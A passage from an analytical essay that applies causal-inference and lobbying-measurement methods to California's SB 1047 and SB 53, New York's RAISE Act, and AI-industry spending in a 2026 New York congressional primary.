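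Newsom still presented himself as undecided on 17 September, when he had already received the House Democrats' letter, companies had been campaigning for months, and he had held his own views for years. If any of these had been enough by itself, he should already have decided. If he was sincere, he was close to the line between signing and vetoing, and even a small push in the last twelve days could have been necessary for the veto. Extreme overdetermination is then unlikely, and what matters most is who reached him in those days, which the public record doesn't show. If he was pretending, spending in September probably came too late to matter, though earlier spending might still have helped to convince him.

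## California's SB 53 and the role of experts

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another frontier AI bill by Senator Wiener. Researchers can compare the two decisions to look for what differed, which they could not do with the veto alone.

The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37–0 on 28 May 2025, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Amendments in the Assembly then added the bill's main duties. The Assembly passed this version on 12 September with 59 votes, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate accepted it the next day by 29–8. Both final votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, a threshold SB 1047 had missed in the Assembly.

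### The method of difference

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill called the logic of such comparisons the method of difference. It needs one case in which an outcome occurred and one in which it didn't. If the two cases are alike in every relevant respect except one, that difference is the cause of the outcome, or a necessary part of the cause. Someone who studies governors can't create such a pair, as a chemist can by heating one of two identical samples, and has to use cases that have already occurred.

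Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, but both were California bills with the same author and many of the same opponents. Factors that stayed the same can't explain the different outcomes by themselves. For example, Newsom's veto message cited the number of leading AI companies in California, and so did the signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). If he feared losing those companies, he had the same reason both times. But a constant factor can still matter in combination with one that changed. Worry about companies leaving might lead a governor to veto a strict bill and sign a mild one.

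At least six things that could have affected Newsom's decision changed between the two bills.

| What changed | September 2024 | September 2025 | What the change favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill's duties | Outside audits, a shutdown capability, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and penalties for harm based on training costs | Developers publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and pay at most $1 million per violation | Prior views, if Newsom had always accepted mild rules; argument, if Wiener had answered his objections |
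| Company positions | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill; Anthropic took no explicit side | Anthropic supported the bill; trade associations opposed it or asked for changes | Spending, if a weaker campaign left Newsom free to sign |
| Expert advice | Prominent researchers disagreed about the bill | A panel that Newsom had appointed recommended more transparency | Expert |
| Evidence of danger | Developers had reported less alarming test results | Developers reported that their models might soon help novices make biological weapons | Argument |
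| Federal policy | President Biden's executive order on AI safety was in force | President Trump had rescinded it, and his spending bill had at first included a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Argument, if state rules now seemed more necessary; or rivalry with Trump, which is outside the four explanations |
| Election money | Leading the Future did not exist | Leading the Future was preparing to spend heavily on the 2026 elections | Evidence against spending, if more money should make a governor more cautious |

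The first row follows the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Companies' 2024 positions come from Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* and Brice's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024).

SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, as their penalties show. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused serious harm could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, for failures such as not publishing a required document.

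Any one of the six changes, or any combination of them, could explain why Newsom signed. That makes 63 (2⁶ − 1) possible explanations, all of which fit the two outcomes equally well. The changes also influenced each other. Anthropic told legislators that it supported SB 53 partly because the bill relied on disclosure instead of SB 1047's technical mandates and followed the panel's approach. So the panel may have affected the bill, and the bill then affected the company's position. If the industry's 2024 campaign led Wiener to ask for less, the mild bill that Newsom signed was also partly the industry's success.

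To separate the effect of the bill's contents from the effect of the panel, a researcher would need to compare a strict bill and a mild bill both before and after the panel. California provides only a strict bill before and a mild bill after. AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, is a rough substitute for a mild bill before the panel. Newsom signed it in 2024, so he didn't need a panel to accept a duty of transparency, although AB 2013 doesn't deal with catastrophic risks. California has no substitute for a strict bill after the panel, because legislators removed the audits from SB 53 before it reached Newsom.

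### Fei-Fei Li's article and her company

Comparing the two bills can't establish whether experts made the difference, but what the experts did is unusually well documented. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, criticized SB 1047 in Fortune on 6 August 2024. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that the bill would hold developers liable for misuse they couldn't predict, and that its shutdown requirement would scare programmers away from open-source models, on which academic researchers depend. She also thought that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes and that its $100 million threshold was arbitrary. She offered to work with Wiener on a better bill.

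The California Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business, publicised the article the next day in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Fortune (2024) reported that by late August, Nancy Pelosi and the eight House Democrats who had asked for a veto were on Li's side. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, used her as its example of disagreement from civil society and the public sector, so its readers would have taken her for an independent voice.

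Li also had a company, World Labs, which had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Brice. Its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill. Neither Li's article nor Fortune's description of her mentioned the company. The connection was public, but few people seem to have noticed it. When a commenter on a post by Marcus linked to a July 2024 Verge report about World Labs and its investors, someone replied that this was news.

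An investment in a startup isn't political money unless the investor means it to affect policy, and a company led by a famous AI researcher has obvious commercial appeal. Nobody has produced evidence that Andreessen Horowitz invested to gain an ally. But the investment could have influenced what Li thought about the bill, or how willing she was to oppose it publicly.

Other experts disagreed with Li. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, replied in Fortune on 15 August that he had enormous respect for her work but disagreed about the bill (Bengio, 2024, *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*). The AI critic Gary Marcus disputed her account of the liability rule in *Dear Fei-Fei*, and the Harvard law professor Lessig (2024) accused powerful technology interests of trying to kill the bill. Expert opinion is therefore an incomplete explanation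 of the veto without a reason why Newsom would have followed Li and not Bengio.

Newsom's veto message is weak evidence that Li's article persuaded him. Her complaint that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes resembles his complaint that it ignored how people would use a model. But they objected to the bill's threshold for nearly opposite reasons. Li feared that it might one day cover universities, while Newsom feared that it left out small, dangerous models. He also didn't repeat her points about liability or academic research.

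### The panel and its report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop rules for AI. In his veto message, he had objected that SB 1047 was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", and he asked the experts to produce one. Li led the panel with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was president of the Carnegie Endowment.

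The panel published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose more about their models and outsiders can check the disclosures. They also argued that policymakers needn't wait for harm before acting, just as nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. They wrote that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. For example, OpenAI had reported in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

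SB 53's findings cite the report (ETO, *California SB 53*, 2025), and the bill's sponsors matched its provisions to the panel's recommendations one by one. But the law omits some recommendations and weakens others.

| What the panel recommended | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety and security practices | Large developers publish a framework that covers both |
| Disclosure of testing before release | Large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
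| Disclosure of where training data comes from and how people use the models | Nothing about data, and only the intended uses of a model |
| Risk assessment by third parties | Developers disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but don't have to involve any |
| Legal protection for independent researchers who test models | Nothing |
| Clear protection for whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on safety risks, but not for contractors |
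| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from the public |
| Thresholds that can change as the technology does | A state department suggests updates, which only the legislature can adopt |
| No general thresholds based on the size of a company | The main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |

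An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the removal of this requirement among 13 ways in which legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The panel had left open whether those protections should cover contractors, so excluding them doesn't contradict its advice. Dropping the audits is harder to reconcile with the panel's report, which called third-party assessment essential.

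This is good evidence that opponents shaped the text, because legislative staff explained at the time why the cuts were made. As with the amendments to SB 1047, it doesn't show that the opponents' money was necessary, although a trade association's members pay for the staff who write its letters and the lobbyists who follow up on them.

Opponents also used the panel's report, which had given Wiener's supporters most of their reasons to pass the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told Wiener that the bill should change because small companies could also build dangerous models, and they quoted the panel's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size.

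### How much of an expert's influence belongs to her funder

Suppose that Li's opposition did make the veto more likely. How much of that effect belongs to her investors depends on what she would have done without their money. This is a question of mediation. The effect of the money through the expert is:

(m₁ − m₀) × d

Here m₁ and m₀ are the probabilities that she publicly opposes the bill with and without the funding, and d is how much her opposition raises the chance of a veto. The share of her effect due to the money is (m₁ − m₀) / m₁. This is again the formula for the probability of necessity, with the same assumption that the money never turns an opponent into a supporter.

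The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that the expert has a 90% chance of opposing the bill if she has the funding, and that her opposition raises the chance of a veto by 10 percentage points. Her expected effect on the chance of a veto is then 9 percentage points.

| Chance that she would oppose the bill without the money | Effect of the money through her | Share of her effect that belongs to the money |
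|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 points | 0% |
| 72% | 1.8 points | 20% |
| 45% | 4.5 points | 50% |
| 0% | 9 points | 100% |

If the expert would have said the same thing anyway, none of her effect is due to the money, however influential she was and however much she received, unless the money made her more influential. Suppose she opposes the bill with probability 90% in either case, but her opposition adds 6 points if nobody promotes it and 10 points if a paid campaign does. The money then adds 0.9 × 4, or 3.6 points, which is 40% of her effect. The Chamber of Commerce's promotion of Li's article is a small example of how money can increase an expert's influence.

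An investor may also choose experts who already agree with them, just as donors choose friendly legislators. In that case, funded experts will oppose regulation more often than other experts even if the funding never changes anyone's mind.

The most useful evidence for estimating m₀ would be statements that Li made about the same issue before she began looking for investors. The date the money arrived is too late a cutoff, because a founder may already avoid offending the people she hopes will fund her. In her article, Li wrote that she had been urging Biden over the past year to invest in AI education and research. If so, her concern for academic researchers may be older than the funding, but that doesn't show what she thought about developers' liability.

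A researcher could also compare Li with similar experts who had no such investors. Suppose 8 out of 10 computer scientists with venture funding opposed SB 1047, as did 6 out of 10 with the same standing but no funding. The money would then account for (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 25%, of the funded group's opposition. Even this could be too high, because people who dislike regulation may be more likely to start companies. The same comparison would work for experts who supported the bill and had funding from groups that wanted it to pass.

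Positions that go against a funder's interests are also informative. Li co-led a report that called for outside assessment of AI models and drew lessons from the tobacco and oil industries' concealment of risks. When Newsom signed SB 53, she, Chayes and Cuéllar said the law moved the state towards their principles. Someone who repeated what her investors wanted would have been less likely to do either. But this evidence isn't strong, because the law's main duties fall on companies much larger than a young startup.

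Private documents would be the best evidence, but no such documents about Li are public. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, published a booklet in 1980 that played down climate change and misrepresented what scientists thought. Six months earlier, an engineer had warned the association's own task force that warming could halt world economic growth. Comparing private statements with published ones showed that the industry's public doubts were not sincere. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives.

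On the available evidence, m₀ is probably fairly high. Li's worries about academic research fit her job at Stanford, and Mozilla and the House Democrats raised the same concern about open-source software though they weren't in business with Andreessen Horowitz. The investment may still have had some effect, but very little evidence supports the claim that investors bought her opposition.

### Did the panel change Newsom's mind?

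The strongest claim for the experts' influence is that the panel persuaded Newsom to accept a kind of law he had vetoed. A sceptic would reply that he appointed the panel to justify a choice he had already made. Newsom announced the panel on the same day as the veto, so the panel could have affected only his later decision on SB 53.

Newsom's own account is weak evidence of whether the panel changed his mind. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he called the report a "roadmap" and wrote that SB 53 built on it. He would have written that whether the panel had persuaded him or he had only wanted political cover, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

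Newsom's veto message supports the sceptic's view. In it, he accepted that California needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and that the state might have to act without Congress, so he didn't need much persuading to sign a mild bill a year later. His choice of Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, is also consistent with wanting support for his veto, although he may simply have respected her judgement.

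The threshold is even stronger evidence for the sceptic. The panel partly agreed with Newsom's complaint about SB 1047's limited coverage, warning that small companies could build risky models. Yet the bill he signed has much the same limit, and it addresses smaller developers' models only with a finding that they may need additional legislation in the future. If the panel's advice had guided him, he should have been hardest to satisfy on this point.

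But the panel exercised its own judgment. The report had 23 authors, and its 24 named reviewers included Bengio and Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047. It found growing evidence of catastrophic risk, which would have been of little use to a governor who only wanted to justify a veto. The report was more useful to him by June 2025, when signing an AI safety bill was also a way to oppose Trump. That month, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the report as California's answer to the proposed ban on state AI laws.

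A third explanation, that the panel changed the bill more than it changed Newsom, fits the evidence better than either of these. The panel gave Wiener a list of duties backed by the governor's own experts, and Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill built on a report he had commissioned. The experts could therefore have been necessary for the signature even if Newsom never changed his mind. The main doubt is whether Wiener would have written a similar bill without them. He introduced SB 53 in January 2025, ten weeks before the panel's draft appeared, and Newsom's earlier veto had already given him a reason to propose a milder bill.

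Two pieces of evidence could change this assessment. One is the date Newsom first asked Li to lead the panel. If he asked her before 17 September 2024, when he said publicly that he was undecided, he was probably already planning the veto. The other is the correspondence between his staff and Wiener's in the summer of 2025. Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation", but didn't say which changes the governor's office had requested. If the office asked him to remove the audits, Newsom overruled his own experts on one of their central recommendations. If Wiener removed them to satisfy the trade associations, the industry had more influence than the panel over what the final text said about audits.

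## New York's RAISE Act and what changes in a text reveal

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to replace most of its text with wording from California's law. The bill's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, still claimed a victory "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) was less positive.

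Both descriptions are fair, because the sponsors were comparing the law with other states' laws and the reporters were comparing it with the June bill. Researchers can use the successive drafts to measure how close each side came to what it wanted, which political scientists call preference attainment. They can learn much less from the drafts about why the text changed.

### Signing a bill in order to change it

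A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can, instead of vetoing it, send legislators a marked-up version, called a redline, and offer to sign the original if they agree to amend it afterwards. The second bill is called a chapter amendment. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) explains that the governor, the Assembly and the Senate must all agree to it, and that the original text is the law until they pass it. If a new law caps campaign contributions at $2,000 and the amendment would raise the cap to $12,000, the cap is $2,000 until the amendment passes. Reinvent Albany knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had stopped or vetoed.

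This practice gives a group that lost in the legislature a second chance, mainly by persuading the governor. New York Focus' *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (2024) describes a bill to ban certain pesticides. After it passed, the New York Farm Bureau, an agricultural industry group, raised concerns, and Hochul's office negotiated a waiver for farmers. The group's president publicly thanked her for the amendments. Legislators can accept such changes because they still get to announce a new law.

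The public normally sees a chapter amendment only when legislators introduce it, but reporters obtained Hochul's redline of the RAISE Act while the two sides were still negotiating. Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that she issued it on Tuesday 9 December, which began ten days of talks. Her draft crossed out the whole bill and substituted text nearly identical to SB 53. Some accounts of the draft relied on unnamed sources, but Bloomberg Government's reporters had seen it themselves when they wrote *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025).

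When Hochul signed the bill, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Legislators introduced the agreed amendments in January 2026, and she signed them on 27 March. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What each side asked for and what it got

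The June bill is the best record with a date of what the sponsors wanted. They set out to pass a law stronger than California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

The industry's requests are harder to determine. Dayen reported that a representative of Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York technology companies, told The New York Times late in 2025 that the group wanted the RAISE Act to resemble California's law, SB 53, more closely. SB 53 can therefore serve as an approximation of Tech:NYC's position on each provision. Other opponents wanted less regulation. In December, the super PAC Leading the Future attacked the bill in an advertisement as part of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", an objection that would apply to almost any New York AI law.

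The table compares the RAISE bill as passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) with California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026).

| Provision | June 2025 bill (the sponsors' request) | SB 53 (stand-in for Tech:NYC's request) | Final New York law | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
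| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 | SB 53 |
| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule | SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | June bill |
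| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | SB 53 |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban | SB 53 |
| Oversight | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division receive documents | The state's emergency services office receives reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports, can write rules, and charges developers for its costs | Neither: it goes further than both |

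The change in coverage matters most for companies that spend heavily on training before they earn much. A startup could raise a billion dollars, build one of the most capable models, and avoid the main duties because it had little revenue. City & State noted that the June bill's cost test would also have covered Chinese developers, which tend to have lower revenue.

The sponsors succeeded on the reporting deadline, but the final law narrowed when companies must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Under the June bill, a theft counted as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law uses California's definition, under which a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company may therefore have nothing to report until someone is hurt. A researcher who scored only the deadline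 would miss this change and record a complete win for the sponsors.

### Measuring the gain

A spatial measure places each version of a law, and each group's ideal version, on the same line. In its simplest form:

gain = distance from the group's ideal to the baseline − distance from the group's ideal to the outcome

The baseline is the version the researcher measures the gain against. A positive gain means the outcome is closer to the group's ideal than the baseline was.

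Suppose that, on a scale of strength, no law is 0, the June bill is 100, and the final law is 60. These numbers are only illustrative. California's SB 53, placed here at 50, is a third possible baseline. Lapowsky pointed out in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that large developers already had to obey SB 53, so they would have faced its duties even if Hochul had vetoed the RAISE Act.

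| Group's ideal | Gain from no law (0) | Gain from SB 53 (50) | Gain from the June bill (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no law | −60 | −10 | +40 |
| 30, a weak law | 0 | −10 | +40 |
| 55, slightly more than SB 53 | +50 | 0 | +40 |
| 100, the June bill | +60 | +10 | −40 |

A group that wanted no law lost 60 points compared with having no law but gained 40 compared with the June bill. A firm whose ideal was 55 gained in both comparisons. Every group with an ideal of 60 or below gained exactly 40 points compared with the June bill, so that comparison can't distinguish a company that wanted no regulation from one that was happy with California's. The first two columns of results fit the sponsors' claim of victory, while the last fits complaints that the law was watered down.

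Researchers have to choose the baseline that matches the claim. The June bill is the right one for a claim that the industry weakened the bill after it passed, but it leaves out earlier concessions. The New York State Senate's first version, from March 2025, required developers to "specify" reasonable protections, and the June bill required them only to "describe" them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts also included outside audits and whistleblower protections. The June bill had neither, so Hochul's rewrite did not remove them.

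Scoring a law at 60 also depends on an unstated judgement about how much each provision matters, so two people who agree on what the law says can still disagree about who won. Suppose a researcher scores five features of the final law, again with 0 for no law and 100 for the June bill. She gives coverage 60, incident reporting 90, penalties 10, the ban on releasing dangerous models 0, and oversight 140, since the new office goes beyond anything in the June bill. Only the 10 follows directly from the texts, because the maximum penalties fell to a tenth of those in the June bill. The average is 60. If she thinks the ban mattered as much as the other four features combined, the law's score falls to 37.5. If she gives that weight to oversight instead, it rises to 90.

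Even with the positions fixed, the choice of spatial measure affects a study's findings, as Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall showed in *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) by comparing several measures using simulations and data on EU lobbying.

### From gains to influence

A group's gain would measure its influence only if the baseline were the outcome that would have occurred without its efforts. Suppose the final law would have been at 65 if the industry had spent nothing. Then the money accounts for 5 of the 40 points gained by the group that wanted no law, and the group would have gained the other 35 anyway. If the law would have been at 90 without the money, the money accounts for 30 points. The gain is 40 in either case, and the texts alone can't establish where the law would have been without the money.

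In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews wrote that the changes came "after pressure from the technology industry" conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. That order of events is correct, but it is consistent with several explanations.

Hochul may have wanted the same changes as the industry. In another paper, Bernhagen and colleagues note that groups find it easier to influence policymakers who are already well disposed towards them. Hochul's stated reason can be partly tested against the changes she proposed. The June bill told developers to take "appropriate safeguards" against "unreasonable risk", and a governor could sincerely find that too vague. But vagueness can't explain her proposals to replace a 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one and to cut a $10 million penalty to $1 million, because the original figures were specific. Either a wish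 to match California or a wish to satisfy the industry could explain all of these changes.

A record of what Hochul's staff said about the bill before it passed would be better evidence. If they asked the sponsors in the spring for lower penalties and no ban on releases, her views probably came before the autumn campaign. If they didn't object to the penalties or the ban, something changed her position later. SB 53 might have been the cause, since in June California had not yet enacted a law for New York to copy.

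The sponsors may also have asked for more than they expected to get. A legislator who knows that governors rewrite bills has a reason to pass a strict one and leave room for concessions. In that case, the 40 points that the sponsors appear to have lost were partly a bargaining position. Bores did call the result proof that SB 53 was not the ceiling on AI safety. But Gounardes kept asking for more. In 2026 he sponsored a bill for yearly outside audits, described in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, and another for minimum safety standards, described in LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The second resembles the lost ban on releases because it is meant to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. This suggests that he actually wanted strict rules, although introducing a bill is easy for a legislator. A private note stating what the sponsors would settle for would be much stronger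 evidence.

### Tracing the words

Copied wording is the best evidence that the final law came from California. The final law opens with a statement of findings, which the June bill lacked, and lists "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers. The same phrase appears in California's SB 53, also between medicine and climate research, and it suits California, where wildfires are a major political issue. The surrounding findings also match SB 53's almost word for word, which makes it less likely that someone in Albany thought of the phrase independently.

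This shows where the text came from, but not why Hochul chose it. She could have copied SB 53 to please donors, to avoid being attacked, to give companies one set of rules, or to save her staff the work of drafting. The wildfire phrase is about equally likely under each of these motives, so its likelihood ratio for any two of them is close to 1.

The template also makes it harder to attribute the outcome to money spent in New York. Hochul's proposed $1 million penalty came from SB 53, where it was a concession to the bill's opponents. If the industry's lobbying in Sacramento won that concession, it also helped lower the penalty in New York, even if nobody in the industry spoke to Hochul. A researcher who looked only at New York lobbying records would miss this influence and might wrongly attribute the lower penalty to spending in New York.

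To show that a particular group supplied the text, a researcher needs wording that the group and the governor share but that SB 53 doesn't contain. If a trade group's November memo and the December redline had both changed the same sentence of SB 53 in the same way, the memo would be the probable source of the change. If both only repeat SB 53, their resemblance doesn't show that the governor drew on the memo, because they have a common source.

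Lapowsky's reporting offers some evidence that Tech:NYC did not dictate the redline. According to her sources, the group had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and Hochul's proposal ignored those preferences. The sources were unnamed and plainly unhappy with the governor, so they had a motive to portray her as going further than the lobbyists. Even if they were right, she could have been responding to other companies or choosing a text she knew the industry could tolerate.

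The clearest influence visible in the drafts is the sponsors'. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" various risks, while the final New York law requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. City & State reported that legislators won these changes and the 72-hour deadline in the December talks. Hochul had at first treated her proposal as a best offer, so she probably wouldn't have made the changes unprompted. If her redline was at 50 on the invented scale, the sponsors moved the law 10 points towards their ideal, even though they ended up 40 points short of the June bill. A study that used only the June bill as its baseline would miss this gain and count the sponsors as losers.

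### Matching dates with money

Dür recommends combining methods because each has different weaknesses. For the RAISE Act, that means comparing the changes in the text with the dates of meetings and payments.

Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, each held a fundraiser for Hochul in the weeks before the redline. But Bores had also recently held one, which raised $250,000 for her campaign, according to Lapowsky. If donations decided the outcome, the supporters' money should have counted too, and Dayen doesn't say how much the technology fundraisers raised. Some of Dayen's sources suggested that Hochul let the bill sit on her desk to collect from both sides, which would explain the delay but not which side she chose. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky, as any governor's spokesperson would, that donations have no effect on government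 decisions.

Opponents also paid for public campaigning. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025 and sent residents text messages urging them to oppose the RAISE Act. The super PAC Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress, in the same week as the redline. One of Lapowsky's sources, who had read the redline, had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul, but didn't claim to know what she was thinking. Her staff had probably begun drafting before that week, in which case the advertisement came too late to cause the rewrite, though the group's earlier threats against Bores came early enough to have done so.

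The most useful missing fact is the date Hochul's staff first decided to use California's text. They are very unlikely to have decided before September, when SB 53 took its final form. If they had a full draft based on SB 53 by early October, before the fundraisers, those events can't explain the choice, although earlier donations or threats still might. If they spent the autumn on lighter edits to the June bill and switched to SB 53 only after the fundraisers, the spending explanation would be considerably more likely, especially if no other event that autumn, such as a new federal threat to state AI laws, could account for the switch.

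## The 2026 New York primary and the effect of election spending

Leading the Future began running advertisements against Alex Bores while Hochul was rewriting the RAISE Act, as part of a campaign to keep him out of Congress. Bores, the act's sponsor in the Assembly, was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan that Representative Jerry Nadler was leaving. On 23 June 2026, Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by about 39% to 35%.

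An election is in some ways easier to study than a veto, because the vote count is public and pollsters and betting markets follow the race. But a super PAC that attacks a candidate may want to keep him out of office or to discourage other politicians from doing what he did, and it can achieve either goal without the other.

### The money on each side

| Source | Amount | Side | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
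| Think Big, Leading the Future's arm for Democratic races | Over $8 million | Against Bores | Mainly Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network | Over $13 million | For Bores | A network that Anthropic funds indirectly |
| You Can Push Back | $3.3 million | For Bores | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
| DREAM NYC | $2.5 million | For Bores | AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement |
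| Michael Bloomberg | At least $10 million | For Lasher | The former mayor himself |

The amounts come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, and Scripps News found the same Think Big total in federal election records. Other counts differ slightly. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used those records to calculate that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. NDTV Profit put Public First's share at $15 million.

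Anthropic's part in the election spending is less direct than many accounts suggest. It supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, had raised, according to Scripps News, but Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. This condition may restrict less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a nonprofit's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

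Groups that favour regulation outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so the side with less AI money won. With Bloomberg's money included, outside spending was nearly even, at about $18 million for Lasher or against Bores and $19 million for Bores. Lasher had once worked for Bloomberg, which explains Bloomberg's support for him without reference to AI.

### The race without the $8 million

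Bores lost by four points. The advertisements could have decided the race by moving 2 voters in every 100 from him to Lasher, because each switch lowers Bores's total and raises Lasher's. They would have needed to move about twice as many if those voters chose other candidates or stayed at home instead.

An estimate of what would have happened without the $8 million must also leave out any reactions it provoked. Transformer reported that the attacks made the primary a national story, with plenty of favourable coverage of Bores, and that the backlash helped to increase the safety groups' spending on him. The table shows who would have won under different assumptions, using invented effects that each change the gap between the two men.

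| Points the attacks cost Bores | Points he gained from publicity and help they provoked | Result without the $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | Bores wins by 2 |
| 6 | 3 | Lasher wins by 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Lasher wins by 2 |
| 2 | 5 | Lasher wins by 7 |

Two people could agree that the advertisements reduced Bores's vote by six points and still disagree about whether the spending caused his defeat, if only one of them counts the reaction to the advertisements. Both approaches are legitimate. Holding the reaction fixed shows whether the advertisements persuaded voters, while removing it along with the attacks shows whether Leading the Future would have done better to stay out of the race.

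### Why the odds and the polls are poor baselines

The betting odds seem to allow a before-and-after comparison. Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, gave Bores a 10% chance of winning the primary when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and 31% on the day before the vote. His chances roughly tripled while the group spent $8 million to defeat him.

But Lasher's chances also rose, from 61% to 68%. The other candidates had 29% between them in November and 1% at the end, so both men gained as the field thinned. Bores's share of the two men's combined chances rose from 14% (10/71) to 31% (31/99). That is still a large improvement, but it reflects everything that happened in seven months, including $19 million of spending on his behalf. The November price may also have already reflected the expected effect of the attacks, since traders who expected the group to target Bores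 would have lowered his odds before it bought an advertisement.

The polls came too late to serve as a baseline. Independent polling in April had Bores nine points behind. In May, some polls put him ahead, and none showed a gap of more than four points. But Think Big had already spent $1.1 million against him before the first primaries in March, according to the Los Angeles Times, so voters polled in April could already have seen its attacks.

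Polls are also imprecise about the gap between two candidates. In a random sample of 500 voters with Bores at 35% and Lasher at 39%, the margin of error on Lasher's lead is about 7.5 points. A drop in his lead from nine points to four between two such polls could easily be chance. Several May polls showed a close race, which is better evidence that Bores gained ground. If he did, it was while both sides were advertising, and the polls can't show how much more he would have gained without the attacks.

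### How far advertising moves primary voters

Voters in a general election can rely on party labels, so campaigns have little influence on their choice. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. They did find persuasive effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters choose. Most of the experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, so they are less informative about television ads.

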